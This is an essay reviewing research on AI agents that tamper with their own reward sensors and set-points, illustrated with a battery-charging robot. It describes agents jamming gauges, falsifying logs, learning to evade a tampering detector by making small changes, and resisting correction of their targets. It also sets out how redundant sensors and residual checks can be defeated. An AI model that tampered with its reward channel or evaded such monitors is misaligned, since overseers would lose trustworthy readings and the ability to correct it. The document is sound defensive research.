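The constraint stops the robot from falsifying its sensor when its reward comes from the gauge and its model tracks the true charge. It also blocks artificial satiation if the model represents the charger as dead. It would stop the robot from changing its target by manipulating the evidence, but Everitt and Hutter leave agents that directly modify themselves to a companion paper. The constraint can also permit an action that disables the sensor. For example, if an accurate signal would certainly be 0, the constraint allows the robot to jam the sensor at 0, although the robot has no motive to do so.

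Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a toy model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted to choose only states where the sensor was accurate. The algorithm behaved as the theorem predicts, but the agent had an exact model and only ten possible goals to consider.

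The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, but a self-regulating agent acts continually. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the theorem to many steps and how closely the two sets of beliefs must match. The beliefs won't match exactly in a learned model, so a strict test might forbid every action. If the designer tolerated a difference of five percentage points, the robot could stay at 40 and raise its chance of seeing a 1 from 25% to 30%.

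### Rating actions the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the learning process itself. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore looks only for the action with the highest approval now, with a discount factor of zero. At each step, it

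1. draws an action from its policy and carries it out;
2. independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy;
3. receives a rating of the query, which the action it carried out may have corrupted;
4. makes the query more or less likely according to that rating.

Suppose the robot can either charge, with an approval of 1, or tamper, with an approval of 0. Tampering adds 5 to whatever rating arrives on that step. If the robot received ratings for the actions it carried out, charging would get 1 and tampering 5, so it would learn to tamper. Suppose instead that it asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it carries out, and that it tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions, so charging gets 3.5 and tampering gets 2.5. The difference is still 1, so the robot learns to charge.

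The guarantee holds only if the corruption adds the same amount whatever the query was. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because an action might raise only its own rating. If tampering adds 5 only to queries about tampering, and the robot tampers with probability p, those queries get 5p on average, which exceeds the rating of 1 for charging when p is above 0.2. A robot that rarely tampers would therefore learn to stop, but one that already tampers often would tamper more and more. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

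Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

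| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, sent without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

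The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its rate of 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, matched this rate. Ordinary approval alone removed most of the tampering. Agents trained this way didn't plan ahead, so they tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, but its effect on task reward in the policy-gradient runs was too small to support much of a conclusion. All results except those for ordinary reinforcement learning come from two training runs each.

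The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It ended 98% of episodes with an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so it doesn't give an agent this reason to hide it.

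Decoupled approval is harder to use for a battery. A gauge measures the result of what the robot did, so it can't rate a visit to a charger that the robot didn't make. Someone else has to rate the queried action, which removes one of the main attractions of homeostatic reward, that an agent can learn from its own needs without an outside evaluator. In REALab, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A supervisor who relies on the robot's gauge could also be misled. If the gauge is jammed at 80, the supervisor will rate charging too low, and independent queries won't correct the error.

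### Whether trained agents plan this way

The arguments about present set-points, beliefs and consistent actions concern what an ideal planner has reason to do, but a trained agent may not plan that way. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that even an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it generally doesn't try to maximise reward. The agent can't look up the reward for an imagined event. It learns to value things that came before reward, and an updating process adjusts those values whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected.

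A robot trained like this might come to value docking. If it later discovered that jamming the gauge also produces reward, it wouldn't necessarily want to jam it. Docking already predicts its reward well, so the updating process has little left to correct. According to the essay, some agents will probably want reward a little, alongside other things, but an agent that wants only reward is less likely.

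A trained robot might therefore leave its gauge alone without these protections, or tamper despite them. If it accidentally knocks the gauge and receives an unexpected reward of 40, the updating process may attach value to the knock. A planner that scores believed charge doesn't prevent this if training still uses the raw reading. The stored target could also have little effect on what the robot has already learned to value, so the technician's correction might work only after more training. The essay predicts that such an agent, once it understands the updating process, will sabotage that process by default unless it has come to value being corrected. A planner that anticipates a new set-point resists change in the same way.

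Uesato and colleagues offer experimental evidence that knowing what the feedback rewards isn't enough to predict behaviour. Their Q-learning agent corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent received the same feedback but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. In a simpler theoretical setting, the uncorrected agent can settle on tampering. The researchers therefore analyse the updates an algorithm makes, without assuming that the agent is maximising anything. Their proofs don't cover how a large neural network generalises to situations it hasn't met in training.

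*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* also describes a design, based on a theory of the brain, that could help a trained planner respond to its body. A learned part predicts that a plan will lead to eating salt, and a simpler part reads the body's salt level directly and sets the current value of eating salt. In the robot, the simpler part would hold the battery target, so changing that target would affect the robot's plans at once, without retraining. The learned prediction could still be wrong. A robot that expected a dead charger to deliver 10 points of charge would keep choosing it until the prediction improved.

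## Protecting the sensors and set-points themselves

The designs in the previous section protect the interoceptive channel only if the agent plans or learns as its designer intended. Engineers can also restrict which parts of the channel the agent can change, and they can check the channel's readings against other measurements. These safeguards can work whatever the agent is trying to do.

### Restricting access

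*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes experiments with simulated agents that could alter parts of their own reward and observation channels. The agents moved around a grid looking for a reward dispenser and planned by simulating possible moves. In one version, stepping on a blue tile replaced the reward signal with a very large number. In others, the tile replaced the reward function, the agent's observations or the rule that produced them. The agents didn't always find the opportunity to tamper, but they used it consistently when they planned far enough ahead.

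A robot's designer can close the equivalent routes. The designer can let the control program read the gauge's memory but not write to it. A separate processor can calculate the drive and send the learner only the resulting reward. A separate program can hold the set-point of 80 so that the robot's own software can't edit it.

These barriers stop the robot from rewriting numbers, but not from physically interfering with its sensors. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, list three ways for an attacker to corrupt a measurement: through software, through the network that carries it, or by tampering with the sensor's hardware or surroundings. Some of these researchers had already shown that an attacker could make drivers lose control of their cars by feeding false signals to the speed sensors of anti-lock brakes. Read-only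 memory likewise wouldn't stop a robot from holding a lamp to its thermometer. To prevent that, the designer would have to put the thermometer where the lamp can't warm it without also warming the body.

If the reward depends on what the robot believes about its charge, the designer also has to protect that belief. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent could edit the stored belief or the routine that updates it, although their experiments cover only the other ways of tampering.

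Some experiments with learning agents support restricting access. Metoyer's agents solved their puzzles far more often without the reset action, and Uesato and colleagues' agents tampered far less often when their rewards bypassed the movable blocks. These experimenters could remove access completely by leaving out an action or sending the reward from outside the simulated world, but this is harder with a robot, because its gauge is in the same physical world as its gripper.

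### Keeping a way to change the target

A set-point that nothing can change is safe from tampering, but nobody can correct it either. For example, a robot with a permanent target of 80 couldn't lower it as its battery aged. An agent that has to adapt its targets needs some mechanism for changing them, and that mechanism also needs protection.

One compromise, proposed by Candia-Rivera, is to keep any change an agent makes to its goals within predefined boundaries. Suppose the robot's target can move only between 60 and 85. At a charge of 40, the robot could lower the target to 60 and reduce its drive from 40 to 20, earning at most 20 from the shift instead of the 40 possible without the limit. But the limit would also prevent a useful change to 55 if the battery became badly worn.

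Another option is to let only a separate maintenance program change the target. But the program needs evidence about the battery, and the robot may be able to influence that evidence. Suppose the program lowers the target when the battery's electrical resistance rises, which is a sign of ageing. Cold also raises the resistance, so the robot could get a lower target by waiting in a cold room before each test.

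A similar weakness could affect the hormone-like control systems in earlier robotics research by Lee and colleagues. These systems adjust a robot's tolerances to suit its surroundings, so a robot accepts a larger energy deficit where energy is plentiful. If the resulting smaller penalty for a deficit counted towards reward, the robot would gain by making its surroundings seem richer in energy than they are.

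A technician could approve each change after testing the battery herself, but the battery would keep ageing until she visited. No published test seems to compare these arrangements on agents with a homeostatic reward.

### Checking the gauge against the current

A second measurement can expose a false reading. Suppose the robot's battery held 80 when a technician last tested it, and a current counter has since recorded a net loss of 40. By that count, the charge should be 40, but the gauge reads 80.

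To interpret this gap, an engineer needs to know how much the two measurements normally differ. If the gauge's error has a standard deviation of 2 and the counter's has one of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. The gap of 40 is 16 times that. An alarm might go off at three standard deviations, or 7.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, sensors that haven't been tampered with would set it off about once in 370 checks.

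The alarm is much less likely to detect small changes. If the robot adds only 5 to the gauge's reading, each check has about a 16% chance of detecting it. A lower threshold would catch more tampering but also produce more false alarms. Uesato and colleagues found that training against an alarm can teach an agent to make such small changes. Sending the alarm only to engineers, without affecting the robot's reward, avoids teaching the robot to evade it.

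A large gap isn't proof of tampering either. A counter that misses 0.1 points of charge per step is off by 40 points after 400 steps, so the robot's software has to correct the count from time to time. If it uses the gauge to do so, the two sensors no longer check each other independently. A gauge jammed at 80 would reset the count to 80, and the gap would disappear.

A second sensor also makes the risk of a flat battery less of a deterrent to tampering, because the robot can falsify one reading and use the other to manage its battery.

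### Comparing readings with a prediction

An engineer can also compare a reading with the value a model predicts. The difference is called a residual. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) describes this as the traditional method of fault detection. A residual close to zero fits normal operation, and a large one suggests a fault.

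The starting point of the prediction matters. In the table, the robot starts at a charge of 40, jams its gauge at 80 on the first step and stays away from the charger. One check predicts the charge from the last independently tested value, and the other predicts it from the gauge's previous reading.

| Step | True charge | Gauge | Residual, predicting from the tested value | Residual, predicting from the previous reading |
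|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39 | 80 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 38 | 80 | 42 | 1 |
| 3 | 37 | 80 | 43 | 1 |

Both checks detect the jump. If nobody acts on the initial alarm, the second check soon stops flagging the jammed gauge, because a residual of 1 is well within the noise. The first check keeps signalling a fault, but it needs a good model of how fast the battery drains.

Traditional fault detection usually uses one residual for each kind of failure. Fawzi and colleagues note that this becomes impractical when an attacker could have corrupted any group of sensors. With 35 sensors, there are 52,360 possible groups of four.

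### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

If two gauges read a battery's charge as 80 and 40, the readings alone can't show which is wrong. If a third gauge reads 40, the one reading 80 is wrong, provided that no more than one of the three is. If a fourth gauge reads 80, two explanations are again equally good. Either the charge is 40 and two gauges read too high, or it is 80 and two read too low.

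Fawzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems, in which the next state and the readings are fixed weighted sums of the current state. An estimator can recover the state despite any q false sensors, whatever their readings, if and only if any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over time. With p sensors, an estimator can therefore tolerate only fewer than p/2 false ones. Almost all linear systems reach this limit, tolerating one false sensor out of three or two out of five.

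The total number of sensors can be misleading. A robot might have ten battery gauges and one thermometer. If the gauges' readings don't depend on temperature, falsifying the thermometer alone is enough to hide the robot's true temperature.

The estimator finds the state by searching for the smallest group of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings. This search can take too long in a large system, so Fawzi and colleagues developed a faster approximation. In tests on a simulated power network with 35 sensors, it always recovered the state with up to four corrupted sensors, and did so in more than 90% of runs with up to 12. They excluded one sensor from the simulated attacks because the other 34 couldn't determine the network's state.

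Real sensors are noisy, so even an uncorrupted sensor's reading won't match the true state exactly. Shoukry and colleagues search for a state and a set of corrupted sensors for which every other sensor's residual stays within a known noise limit. They applied the method to controlling an unmanned ground vehicle. Still, no method can reliably recover the state once half the sensors are corrupted.

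Engineers may not need to know which sensors are false to limit the error in an estimate. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator*, a 2018 paper, describes an estimator whose error is guaranteed to stay within bounds. This can take far fewer sensors than identifying the false ones when many of the system's variables are stable, meaning that disturbances to them die out. For example, if a robot's temperature drifts towards that of its surroundings, an old error in a model's estimate of it fades. An error in the estimated battery charge persists, because the battery loses 1 per step whether it holds 80 or 40.

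Protecting one sensor well can be better than adding several weak ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a theorem about agents that can learn the reward of one state while in another. If at most q states give false information, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states, or from a single state it knows to be safe. For the robot, this suggests that one gauge sealed inside the battery could replace a majority vote among exposed gauges.

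### When the controller is the source

These control theory results assume an attacker outside the control system. A robot that tampers with its own channel violates several of their assumptions.

Fawzi and colleagues assume a limit on how many sensors are false. An outside attacker may have to break into each sensor separately, but a robot that can write to the memory holding all its readings can change every one of them at once. They also assume that the set of attacked sensors stays the same, which is realistic if taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. A robot with write access could falsify different sensors at every step.

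Redundancy can still make accidental tampering less rewarding. Suppose the robot's reward uses the middle value of three gauges, and a knock jams one of them at 80 when the charge is 40. The other two read 39 a step later, so the middle value is 39 and the robot gets −1, the same as for doing nothing. If the software averaged the gauges, the robot would get 12.7 instead. But if nobody repairs the first gauge and another knock jams a second one on the next step, the middle value becomes 80 and the robot gets 41. A robot that plans ahead could deliberately jam both gauges to get this reward.

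The estimator also needs an accurate record of what the controller did. Suppose the robot stays away from the charger but makes its gauge read 50, 60, 70 and 80, and records four steps of charging in its log. A model that relies on the log predicts the same four values, so every residual is zero. The charger's meter would show that no charging took place, as long as the robot couldn't alter that too.

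Even a correct estimate of the battery level doesn't ensure that the robot will charge. Fawzi and colleagues show that an estimator can sometimes recover the state of a system when an attacker has corrupted both its sensors and its actuators, the parts that carry out the controller's commands. But they note that, in general, no control law can then be guaranteed to stabilise the system. In a robot that tampers, the learner chooses the commands, so a protected monitor could detect that the battery is running down but would need its own control over the motors to get the robot to a charger.

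The estimator has to run somewhere the robot can't change it. Fawzi and colleagues consider one arrangement in which a local controller gets accurate readings through a secure wire, while a distant supervisor gets readings over a vulnerable wireless link. A self-regulating robot needs the opposite arrangement, with a trustworthy supervisor, because its local controller may be the source of the false readings. The power-network simulations don't test this case, because none of their false readings came from a learner that benefited from them.

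### Measuring from outside, and measuring something different

A measurement from outside the robot avoids some of these problems. A charging station could record how much energy it delivers, or a technician could test the battery with her own meter. The absence of a record can also reveal an error. A robot with a charge of 40 can't last more than 40 steps without charging, so if it is still moving after 60 steps and no charger has recorded a visit, the charge reading or the chargers' records must be wrong.

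Outside measurement, like outside approval, makes the robot less self-sufficient. Testing only occasionally reduces this dependence, but it leaves the robot time to tamper between tests. A robot that can predict the tests could also restore its gauge just before each one.

Extra sensors don't prevent artificial satiation if they all respond to the same cue. At a dead charger, three contact sensors would all correctly detect contact, and the software would still register the robot as charging. More generally, the 2017 paper on corrupted reward explains that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world where every state gives false information in a consistent way from one where none does.

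A different kind of measurement can expose the mistake. A current sensor would show that no charge is flowing. The gauge would help too. Software that treats contact as a gain of 10 predicts a charge of 50 after one step, but the gauge reads 39, and the residual of 11 is above the alarm threshold of 7.5.

Researchers have also looked for ways to detect when every measurement is misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for testing such methods on large language models. Each case includes several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. When all of them indicate success, the method must distinguish real success from tampering. People can rule out tampering in one set of cases, but in a wider set they don't know which successes are false. The paper reports considerable room for better techniques. The tests use learned models,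 but these models judge text and don't regulate a body.

### What proposals for interoceptive AI include

Lee and colleagues don't discuss agents that tamper with their internal sensors, or how to protect those sensors. They mention system health management, the engineering field that monitors spacecraft and aircraft for damage and faults, as an example of something like interoception in machines, but they don't consider using its methods to defend against the agent itself. They close with a general call for discussion of ethics and governance.

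Candia-Rivera comes closer to the problem by warning that internal signals can become "unintended optimization targets", so that an agent improves its internal measures while doing its task worse or harming its user. He recommends tying internal variables to outside rules, limiting the strength of internal drives, separating monitoring variables from action policies, and auditing agents for reward hacking. He doesn't list an agent falsifying its own readings among the risks. He describes the framework as conceptual and not fully validated.

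The separation he recommends is hard to reconcile with the rest of his framework. If internal variables didn't influence the agent's actions, they would be what he calls passive telemetry. The recommendation makes more sense if it means the agent can use an internal reading but can't write to it.

His proposed tests could be adapted to check this. They expose agents to disturbances such as sensor noise and measure how well their internal variables recover. He also suggests measuring the error in an agent's estimates of its internal state. Researchers could give some agents a way to falsify a reading, then compare every agent's estimates with readings from a meter that none of them can tamper with. Without that meter, an agent that had fixed its sensor reading at the set-point would appear to have recovered perfectly.
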